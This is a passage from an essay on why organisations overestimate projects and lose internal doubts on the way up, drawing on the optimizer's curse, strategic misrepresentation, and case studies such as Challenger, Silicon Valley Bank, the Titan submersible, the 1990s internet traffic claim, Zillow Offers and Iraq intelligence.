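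posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean).

Suppose analysts estimate that a project will earn £30 million, but projects of its kind earn nothing on average. If both standard deviations are £10 million, the fraction in brackets is 100 / (100 + 100), or a half, so the company should expect the project to earn £15 million.

The correction can also change which project the company should choose. Suppose a rival project has an estimate of only £20 million, but the estimate comes from a more careful study with an error standard deviation of £5 million. The fraction is now 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8, so the company should expect £16 million and prefer the rival. A company that picks the highest uncorrected estimate will therefore tend to favour the projects it understands least. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger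 titotal, describes how an uncertain option can rank above a better one in this way.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, applied the same formula to a boss deciding whether to replace a method whose profits he already knows. Suppose the current method earns 100 and the average new method would earn 90. The new methods' true profits and the staff's forecasting errors each have a standard deviation of 15. The staff must then forecast that a new method will earn 110 before the boss should expect it to match the current one. Staff who see him reject a method they forecast to earn 108 may think he is far too conservative.

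The prior is hard to choose, and the corrected estimate depends heavily on it. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. In the £30 million example, a prior standard deviation of £20 million would give a corrected estimate of £24 million, while one of £5 million would give £6 million. The results of similar past projects are the obvious source, so the outside view is a remedy for the optimizer's curse as well as for the planning fallacy. If an outside view improves a company's forecasts, we therefore can't tell from the improvement which of the two had distorted them.

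### Strategic misrepresentation

Martin Wachs and Bent Flyvbjerg argued that much of the optimism is strategic misrepresentation, meaning that promoters deliberately skew forecasts to win approval. This benefits promoters when leaders rarely reverse a decision. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that Sweden very rarely cancels a transport project once it has entered the national investment plan, even if its estimated cost rises. A promoter who gets a project into the plan with a low estimate therefore runs little risk of losing it when the estimate goes up.

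The most direct evidence that some forecasts are deliberately optimistic comes from people in the trade. According to an article in TR News, an American transport research magazine, Wachs wrote that planners and consultants had often "cooked" forecasts to win federal money, and he interviewed consultants about the practice. The article explains that a forecaster can raise predicted passenger numbers without tampering with the computer model, by assuming that jobs in the city centre will multiply or that car ownership will grow slowly. In TransportXtra's *Input data a key source of error in transport project forecasts* (2013), an anonymous planner complains that when he gives clients realistic numbers, they suggest he revise them, and he admits to having worked backwards.

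Such admissions are good evidence that shading happens, because people have little reason to invent them about their own work. They don't establish how common it is, since planners with a grievance are probably the most eager to comment. Surveys of bosses who suspect shading are weaker evidence. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman of finance officers at large American companies, 80% of whom thought that investment proposals overstated revenue. 37% thought the overstatement was intentional, and 36% attributed it to inexperience. But the optimizer's curse would have caused these officers repeated disappointments even if all their staff were honest. Rasmusen notes that a boss can learn to mark down forecasts by the right amount while misunderstanding why he needs to.

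Flyvbjerg also argued in 2009 that if misleading forecasts were honest mistakes, their errors should be less biased and lie more evenly around zero. A study of 210 road and rail projects by Flyvbjerg and his co-authors seems to support him. According to Steins's summary in *The 'Dark Side' Of Transit Forecasting* (2005), forecasts of rail passengers were too high by 106% on average, while about half the road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20% but were not seriously biased in either direction.

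This contrast between rail and road forecasts counts against the idea that all planners share the same optimism, because road planners take an inside view too. It fits the idea that rail promoters needed impressive passenger numbers to justify their projects. However, the rail forecasts were also much less accurate, and larger errors make the optimizer's curse worse, so the contrast is weaker evidence of shading than it would be if both kinds of forecast had been equally noisy.

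Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reject Flyvbjerg's inference. They show that if forecasts influence which projects go ahead, the chosen projects will do worse than forecast on average, even when the forecasts for all the candidates are unbiased. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors that averaged zero, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. With plausible errors, the selected projects had large cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, although the simulation included no optimism or dishonesty. The selected projects were still far better on average than a random selection.

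Selection can inflate a forecast even when only one proposal is presented. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that a project which reaches the public has usually survived earlier rounds in which other ideas were dropped on the basis of preliminary estimates. The same is true of a plan that a chief executive brings to the board without alternatives. If a government demands a higher forecast return, it will choose better projects but overestimate them by more, because a project then needs a higher true value or a larger favourable error to pass.

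Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception and claim only that biased results don't prove it. Their simulation can't establish how much of the real bias comes from selection, because they had no record of how rejected projects would have turned out. They suggest a test that uses only completed projects. If selection is at work and the errors are added to the true values, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turn out to be more valuable. But shading could produce the same pattern, because the promoter of a weak project has the most reason to inflate its value.

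Eliasson's later study followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the plan. Estimated costs rose mostly before construction, and by only 7% on average between the final go-ahead and completion. The early rise fits all three explanations, since early estimates omit problems, help determine which projects enter the plan, and give promoters a chance to deliberately understate costs. But most projects' costs changed little, while a minority's rose enormously. If nearly every promoter had understated costs by a similar proportion, increases should have been much more widespread.

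### When projects compete for one budget

The three causes can operate together. Suppose ten divisions of a company compete for a budget that will pay for one project, and each project would earn £20 million. The divisions' estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £10 million. If the estimates are unbiased, selection alone makes the winning project appear to be worth £35.4 million on average. If every division also takes the inside view and overlooks delays that will cost £5 million, that average rises to £40.4 million.

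Now one division deliberately adds £10 million to its estimate. Its chance of winning rises from 10% to about 34%, although its project is no better than the others. If the other nine divisions do the same, nobody has an advantage, and the winning project appears to be worth £50.4 million, two and a half times its true value. A division that stayed honest while the other nine exaggerated would win less than 2% of the time, so even managers who dislike exaggerating may feel they have to do it.

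An auditor who examined only the winning project would find an overestimate of about £30.4 million but could not divide it between the causes. If she knew the true value of all ten projects, she could separate out the effect of selection. Random errors roughly cancel out across the ten, so the average overestimate would be about £15 million, and selection would account for the winner's other £15.4 million. To divide the £15 million, she would also need to know what the divisions believed when they submitted their figures. If their private drafts were £5 million too high on average, the inside view would account for £5 million and shading for the other £10 million.

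Companies rarely learn what rejected projects would have earned. They can instead study projects that went ahead regardless of their forecasts, such as repairs required by law, because selection can't bias a forecast that played no part in the choice. A company could also fund a few small proposals by lottery and compare their results with those of the proposals it chose on merit. Confidential estimates from staff who gain nothing from approval would help to distinguish honest optimism from deliberate exaggeration. If staff lower their estimates after being reminded how similar projects fared, they had probably neglected the outside view.

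The cause of the optimism matters when a company tries to correct its forecasts. A board that halves every estimate will reduce an honest estimate of £30 million to £15 million. Smith and Winkler's formula gives the same result when the prior mean is zero and the prior and the estimation error have equal standard deviations. But a division that knows the rule and is willing to mislead the board can submit £60 million, which the board will halve to £30 million.

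## Why do doubts inside an organisation fail to stop a decision?

A board can discount an inflated forecast only if it has reason to suspect that the forecast is inflated. Often someone inside the organisation has such a reason, but the board never hears it, or hears a version too weak to act on. Even a leader who hears the doubt in full may demand proof that the doubter can't supply.

### How doubts disappear on the way up

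In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon coined the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. The recipient can't examine the evidence, so she has to trust the sender or start again. At the card-terminal company, for example, the project office passed on the June launch date without the head of engineering's conditions.

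Every large organisation has to leave some uncertainty out of the reports it passes upward, because a chief executive who read every test report would have no time to run the company. If a report goes through four managers and each has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat has only a 41% chance of reaching the top. Managers are also more likely to cut a caveat than a date, because a caveat takes longer to explain and may embarrass whoever passes it on. Caveats can therefore disappear without any strategic misrepresentation.

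Some employees keep their doubts to themselves. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and most recalled an important concern they had felt unable to raise with their boss. They feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers, or thought speaking up would change nothing. Forty interviews can't show how common such silence is, but they suggest why a boss who sincerely asks for bad news may not hear any.

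### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel boosters had failed to keep hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, answered to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who answered to the officials who ran the shuttle programme.

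The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had learnt that the air would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and sooty gas had blown past some of them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought the cold had made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

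Someone on the line objected that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have asked whether he should wait until April to launch.

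Thiokol's staff planned to leave the call for five minutes but stayed away for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That evening, he found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for more data to show that temperature was a serious concern.

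Reversing the burden of proof can reverse a decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose an engineer thinks a seal on the space shuttle has a one-in-ten chance of failing. She can't prove that the flight is safe. She also can't prove that it is unsafe, because it will probably be fine. Managers will keep the shuttle on the ground if they require proof of safety, but launch it if they require proof of danger. If losing the shuttle and its crew is even a hundred times as bad as a delay, they should launch only when the chance of disaster is below 1%. A couple of dozen flights are too few for an engineer to prove a danger that small.

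The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. People on the call compared only the flights with O-ring trouble, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the trouble-free flights and found a clear pattern. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered O-ring erosion, leakage or overheating, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after the results were known. The data also stopped at 53°F, so nobody could have used them to calculate the risk near freezing, but they were enough to answer the objection that temperature didn't matter.

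When the call resumed and Thiokol recommended launching, Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he had done all he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

Reinartz chose not to take the dispute to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich shortly afterwards about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. At five the next morning, Marshall's director heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter was settled. Aldrich testified that he had known nothing of Thiokol's objections, as did his superior at headquarters and the launch director. The launch director added that he would not have launched if he had known.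 He said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done, but he had no chance to consider the objections before the launch.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

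The safety officer for the launch range had taken the outside view by counting past launches of solid-fuel rockets. The count showed 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle launch used two solid-fuel rockets, and both had to work.

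Engineers also disagreed among themselves, and some were evidently less cautious than others. Feynman reports that engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of failure of the shuttle's main engines at 1 in 300, and those at the manufacturer estimated it at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights reassured NASA's managers, but this record was only weak evidence for their estimate of the risk over the engineers'. If the chance of disaster on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, that chance was almost 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

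### How a warning became normal

The booster's designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Later tests showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches cut out of it, and then with 0.125 inches. NASA and Thiokol treated the difference between the damage and these limits as a margin of safety. Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, and the bridge can't be said to have a safety factor of three.

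In February 1985, after the coldest flight yet, Thiokol prepared an 18-page briefing that said low temperatures made leaks more likely but called the risk acceptable. The Rogers Commission found that by the time the analysis reached top officials, it was a single page that did not mention temperature. On a flight that April, gas eroded a ring in a different joint by 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. Marshall imposed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger.

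The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. People accept a departure from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and the accepted departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. In a chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), she explains why the danger was harder to see at the time than in hindsight. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents looked like freak events, while others became so frequent that they seemed to be part of how the shuttle worked.

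The Rogers Commission put more of the blame on managers. It concluded that managers at Thiokol had overridden their engineers to accommodate a major customer, and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, sums up the case against them: they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but failed to prevent a predictable accident.

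Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct too. The Commission's report had led her to picture "amoral, calculating managers", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). She changed her mind after reading the original documents. She told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's rules, and that the Commission had made a mistake.

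The two accounts overlap more than this suggests, because the Commission also found that NASA had accepted growing risks after earlier ones had not led to disaster. They differ most over the managers' conduct. Mulloy's testimony fits Vaughan's account. He said the O-rings were a matter for his own level because the launch broke no existing temperature rule. But Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to report critical problems to him, and he supposed that Marshall's managers had not thought this one serious enough.

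Vaughan's explanation is the better one for the years of flights with damaged seals, when engineers and managers accepted the risk together. It explains less about the final evening, when Thiokol's engineers clearly did not accept the risk and their managers overruled them after hearing from the customer.

An organisation that blames misconduct will replace its managers, but if Vaughan is right, their successors may make the same mistake. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit a wing. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight, and NASA had always treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan notes that engineers wrote a series of worried memos about O-rings before Challenger, but none about foam before Columbia's last flight. They may have come to see foam damage as so normal that they had no doubts for managers to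 suppress.

### How Silicon Valley Bank changed its model

At Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, the warning came from the bank's own risk model. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which would lose value if interest rates rose, while customers could withdraw their deposits at any time. The bank used the model to estimate how much a rise in rates would reduce the value of its assets minus its debts, and set a limit on that loss.

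A bank's estimate of how much it would lose if interest rates rose depends on how long it assumes customers will leave their money in the bank. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of bonds and owes depositors $90 million, so it is worth $10 million. Interest rates then rise by two percentage points, and the bonds lose $10 million in value. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the gain is larger the longer they stay. If the bank assumes they will stay for one year, it gains about $1.8 million on them and loses 82% of its value overall. If it assumes three years, it gains about $5.4 million and loses only 46%. A bank that limits this loss to 50% could therefore pass its own test by changing only the assumption.

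The Federal Reserve described such a change in its April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had breached its long-term risk limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, with interest rates rising, managers assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk but not the real risk. Around the same time, they gave up hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates. In March 2023, the bank announced a large loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank.

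Managers should change a wrong assumption, and these managers had a study of deposits to support the change. But the reviewers judged it poorly supported, because the bank's deposits had grown too quickly for their history to be reliable and rising rates encourage customers to move their money. It would help to know whether the managers would have adopted the same study if it had made the risk look larger.

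The Federal Reserve was not a neutral judge, although it criticised both the bank and its own supervisors. Some of its staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before concluding that a bank had a problem. Thiokol's engineers also had to make a stronger case for caution than they were used to.

### Why leaders grow surer of a plan

By the time a leader hears a doubt, they may already be more confident than the evidence justifies. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) offered entrepreneurs in South Korea and the United States an imaginary business venture, either a laundry additive or a surface for wood furniture. After an introduction, they read four pieces of information that the researchers had written and tested to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. The entrepreneurs rated each piece and said how likely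 they were to commit.

Most participants read the neutral information as support for the choice they already favoured. On average, this distortion was 35% of the maximum possible. It made them more confident, and the more confident they were, the more they distorted the next piece of information. Their average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale, although they had learnt nothing that should have raised it. The same thing happened to people leaning towards rejection, so enthusiasm for the venture can't explain it. Participants' ratings of their own bias were unrelated to their actual bias.

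The researchers did not control how much each person distorted the information, so the link between distortion and growing confidence is only a correlation. They also excluded 31 of the 99 entrepreneurs, including 12 who were completely certain after reading only the introduction.

In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968), Robert Knox and James Inkster studied how commitment affects confidence among bettors at a racecourse. People who had just placed a bet rated their horse's chances higher than people who were about to place one, though nothing about the horses had changed.

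Commitment also affects how people spend. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who gives $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. The students then learnt how the division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after learning that someone else had made the first. Students put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw thought they wanted to justify their earlier decision. Researchers now call this pattern escalation of commitment.

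In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of the later research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues also found that people tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already invested more. Many of the studies used students and imaginary money. Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that the bad news in such experiments is often ambiguous, so investing more may be a reasonable bet. A struggling division may also need money more than a thriving one. These are fair objections to calling every escalation a mistake, but they don't explain why responsibility mattered in Staw's experiment, since both groups of students saw the same results.

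### Is groupthink to blame?

People often blame groupthink when an organisation ignores its doubters. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that members of a close-knit group under pressure may value agreement so highly that they stop raising objections. He based the theory largely on American foreign-policy failures, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. But he knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced how he interpreted the discussions.

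Later tests have given the theory weak and mixed support. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups suggested fewer solutions when their leader pushed a view early, as Janis would have predicted. The group's closeness made little difference, although it is central to his theory. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues used historical accounts of government decisions and found that faulty procedures and overbearing leadership were linked to the symptoms of groupthink, but close-knit groups were not especially prone to them. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records that Janis had not seen, and argued that President Kennedy's political calculations explained it better than a desire for harmony did.

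Groupthink is also a poor fit for most of the Challenger teleconference. The participants worked for two organisations, joined from three places and argued openly for hours. The silence when Reinartz asked for objections looks more like what Janis described, but by then Thiokol's managers had overruled the engineers.

Open disagreement seems to help while it lasts. Boyle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups of four business students had to agree on one of two options. While members still preferred different options, the groups showed no significant distortion and their confidence stayed low. At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Thompson still preferred to wait, but the four managers who made the final decision did not ask for their votes.

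## What happened in four well-documented failures?

After the Challenger disaster, investigators could trace a forecast from the engineers who doubted it to the managers who acted on it. Few failures are so fully documented, but four others come close: the loss of the Titan submersible, the rush to lay internet cable in the late 1990s, Zillow's attempt to buy and resell houses, and the invasion of Iraq.

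### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, a submersible called Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. The dead included the pilot, Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that built Titan. Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Rush chose carbon fibre because it was lighter and would let him carry more people, but nobody knew how many dives the hull could survive.

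OceanGate relied on sensors to detect wear in Titan's hull. Some picked up the sound of cracking in the carbon fibre, and others measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. In a post explaining why no outside body had certified Titan, OceanGate (2019) claimed that this system could detect a weakened hull "well before situations become life-threatening" and leave time to surface.

The U.S. Coast Guard released the transcript of a conversation between Rush and David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, about why the company was not scanning the hull for flaws. OceanGate reasoned that a scan would reveal little and that the acoustic sensors would pick up any serious flaw. The company had some evidence for this forecast. A one-third-scale model had failed at a pressure of 6,500 pounds per square inch, and staff had known at 4,500 that it would fail. If Titan had given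 a warning at the same fraction of its failure pressure on its last dive, when it was sinking at 33 metres a minute, the crew would have had about half an hour.

However, OceanGate built Titan's final hull by a different method. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the NTSB, America's transport accident investigators, describes two more models that OceanGate tested in 2020, both with wrinkles in the carbon fibre. One imploded at a simulated depth of 2,800 metres, and staff stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres when the sensors showed that it was about to fail. OceanGate then decided to build the hull in five layers, hardening each before adding the next, and went straight to a full-size version. It never tested a hull of this kind to failure, so it didn't know what one would sound like before failing. Successful dives couldn't show this, or whether the warning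 would come in time, because the hull survived them.

OceanGate's strength calculations also had a poor record. Its first analysis predicted that the hull would implode at about 13,200 metres, but a scale model imploded at 4,200. The second predicted 7,500 metres, and the model imploded at 2,800. Taking the outside view would have meant dividing the next prediction by about three. The final hull did better than that record suggested. It survived a pressure test to a simulated 4,200 metres and then 13 dives to the Titanic, which lies at about 3,900 metres. But the test did not establish how long the hull would last, and if a hull weakens with use, even a safe dive reduces the margin for the next.

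Outside engineers could have examined the hull before any passengers boarded. Classification societies set standards for ships, review their designs, watch important tests and inspect them regularly. OceanGate planned to have one certify Titan, but Rush decided that this would take too long, and the company dropped the plan in 2018. In its 2019 post, the company argued that certification doesn't ensure that a crew follows safe procedures. This is true, but it doesn't justify going without a check on the hull. The NTSB found no recognised standard specifically for carbon-fibre hulls, so certification might well have been slow. But the societies have a procedure for new technology, and all nine other active submersibles able to dive below 4,000 metres met a society's rules or a military standard.

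Several people objected. In January 2018 Lochridge reported visible gaps between the layers of Titan's first hull, and OceanGate fired him the same month. He later warned in a court filing that the acoustic system might raise the alarm only "milliseconds before an implosion", according to CBS News' *Titan submersible maker OceanGate faced safety lawsuit in 2018*. Dozens of people in the submersible industry signed a letter criticising OceanGate's "experimental" approach. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent it, but Rush received a copy. In 2019 an employee found a crack in the first hull, and the director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic. OceanGate cancelled the trip and later scrapped the hull, but also dismissed the director.

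On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from the Titanic with its second hull, people inside it and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. Staff told passengers that the hull had shifted in its frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering that they should dive again and see what happened. The acoustic system never triggered an alert, and OceanGate had plotted the strain readings against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. After the accident, the NTSB plotted them against depth, which determines the pressure on the hull. On dives before the bang, strain had risen in a straight line as Titan descended. On the next three dives, some readings near the surface no longer followed that line, a sign that layers of the hull had separated.

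OceanGate left Titan outdoors in freezing weather the following winter, and lost it on its first dive to the Titanic in 2023. The NTSB concluded that something had further damaged the hull after the 2022 dives, but could not determine what. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* instead describes damage that built up with each dive. It notes that OceanGate had never tested whether the acoustic system would consistently give enough warning. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the accident preventable and lists "excessive reliance" on the monitoring system among its main causes. It also criticises the government for missing a chance to intervene when Lochridge complained to the workplace-safety agency in 2018.

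Rush piloted the last dive himself, so he presumably believed that Titan was safe. That belief does not excuse what he told customers, because the U.S. Coast Guard found that he had presented Titan as indestructible based on safety margins nobody had confirmed.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

In the late 1990s, telecoms executives and investors often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko put the actual rate at about 100% a year, which he stressed was still unprecedented. Traffic growing at 100% a year would increase eightfold in three years, so a company that planned its network three years ahead using the popular figure would have built about 250 times the capacity it needed.

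In *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the citations behind the claim. A US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 attributed it to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. Its source was a paper from the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of America's telecoms regulator, later wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. The claim had official backing, but Odlyzko complained in *Internet growth myths* that nobody had ever produced hard data to support it.

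Jessica Yu (2010) replied in *off-topic* that she remembered UUNET describing its own traffic over a limited period. If so, UUNET may have been honest, and others may have dropped the qualification when they repeated the claim. A carrier that is winning customers can grow much faster than the internet as a whole. If its share of traffic rises from 10% to 30% while total traffic doubles, its own traffic grows sixfold. But Yu was recalling a statement made more than a decade earlier, and the Commerce Department had clearly understood UUNET to mean all internet traffic.

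Publishing carriers' traffic figures would have been the best check. Until 1995, a government-funded network had carried much of America's internet traffic and provided public data. The private carriers that replaced it did not publish their figures. CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, says in a slide that traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. The popular claim may therefore have been accurate at first, and people may have kept repeating it after growth slowed.

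Sceptics could have found the error without the carriers' data. CAIDA calculated that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by about 16 million. Even on generous assumptions, this would need roughly 500 million people using fast connections around the clock, when most people still used slow modems for about an hour a day. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published much lower growth estimates in 1998. They worked for AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, so investors who wanted to believe the higher figure had an excuse to discount theirs.

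Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and many went bankrupt when demand failed to match their plans. In September 2002 The Wall Street Journal reported that less than 3% of the fibre in the ground was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than adding fibre to it, so a sensible company lays plenty of spare fibre. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, but it had also committed a huge accounting fraud.

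The evidence that the traffic claim was false is much stronger than the evidence that it caused the glut. Companies would probably have built too much even with an accurate forecast of total traffic, because several of them expected to win the same customers. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, which reduced the number of fibres needed. Only WorldCom was acting on its own internal forecast, while its competitors and their investors were relying on WorldCom's figure, which they couldn't inspect. Odlyzko asked people in the industry what they had made of the claim and noted that they had perceived it in very different ways (*question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, 2010).

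### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website known for its automated estimates of home values, began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It paid cash, made minor repairs and tried to resell each home within months. In 2019 it told investors it hoped to be buying 5,000 homes a month and bringing in $20 billion a year within three to five years.

Zillow told shareholders in its letter for the third quarter of 2021 that the business depended on accurately forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. Its margins were thin, so small errors mattered. If Zillow paid $400,000 for a home, expecting to break even, and resold it for 6% less than forecast, it would lose $24,000.

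Because Zillow owned thousands of homes, its errors about individual homes would tend to cancel out, but an error about the whole market would affect every home at once. Sellers also knew about problems that an algorithm might miss, such as a noisy neighbour, and could accept offers that were too high while rejecting those that were too low. Zillow could therefore overpay on average for the homes it bought, even if its offers were right on average. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers choose which sales go ahead.

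Between July and September 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it had written down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to get back. It closed Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The business lost about $880 million before tax that year.

Earlier in 2021, prices had risen faster than Zillow expected, and it had made more per home than planned. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that the forecasts had missed in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. This looks like overprecision, the error that finance chiefs made when forecasting the stock market. A company has less reason to investigate a forecasting error that makes it money, but the unexpected profits were as much a sign of overprecision as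 the later losses.

Zillow had a better check on its forecasts than the other organisations, because each resale tested one within months. It weakened this check by buying three homes for every one it sold, so most of the money at risk depended on forecasts that no sale had yet tested. If it had bought homes only as fast as it sold them, it would have grown more slowly and lost less.

Zillow's filings do not identify anyone inside the company who objected. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's figures to buy more homes. If the allegation is true, the company's growth target was partly to blame, and a more accurate algorithm would not have solved the problem.

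Barton told shareholders that it would be naive to assume such surprises wouldn't happen again, and he closed the business instead of blaming the pandemic and adjusting the model. Closing it was expensive, but Zillow survived, and its main website continued to make money.

### Iraq's weapons and the occupation

Before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, their leaders relied on judgments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that the occupation would be manageable.

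In a joint assessment in October 2002, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. The Robb–Silberman commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

The agencies had reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that its nuclear programme was more advanced than the agencies had thought. But according to the commission, analysts came to require proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons, instead of evidence that it did. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

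The claim that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons factories came mainly from a defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and American agencies had almost no direct contact with him. The commission found that some CIA officers seriously doubted his reliability, but that their doubts did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. State Department analysts had also dissented from the nuclear judgment, and Energy Department specialists rejected the claim that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Anyone who read the October assessment in full could have seen both dissents.

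In Britain, too, the assessments lost their caveats. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers, described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". That September, Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found that the government's published dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

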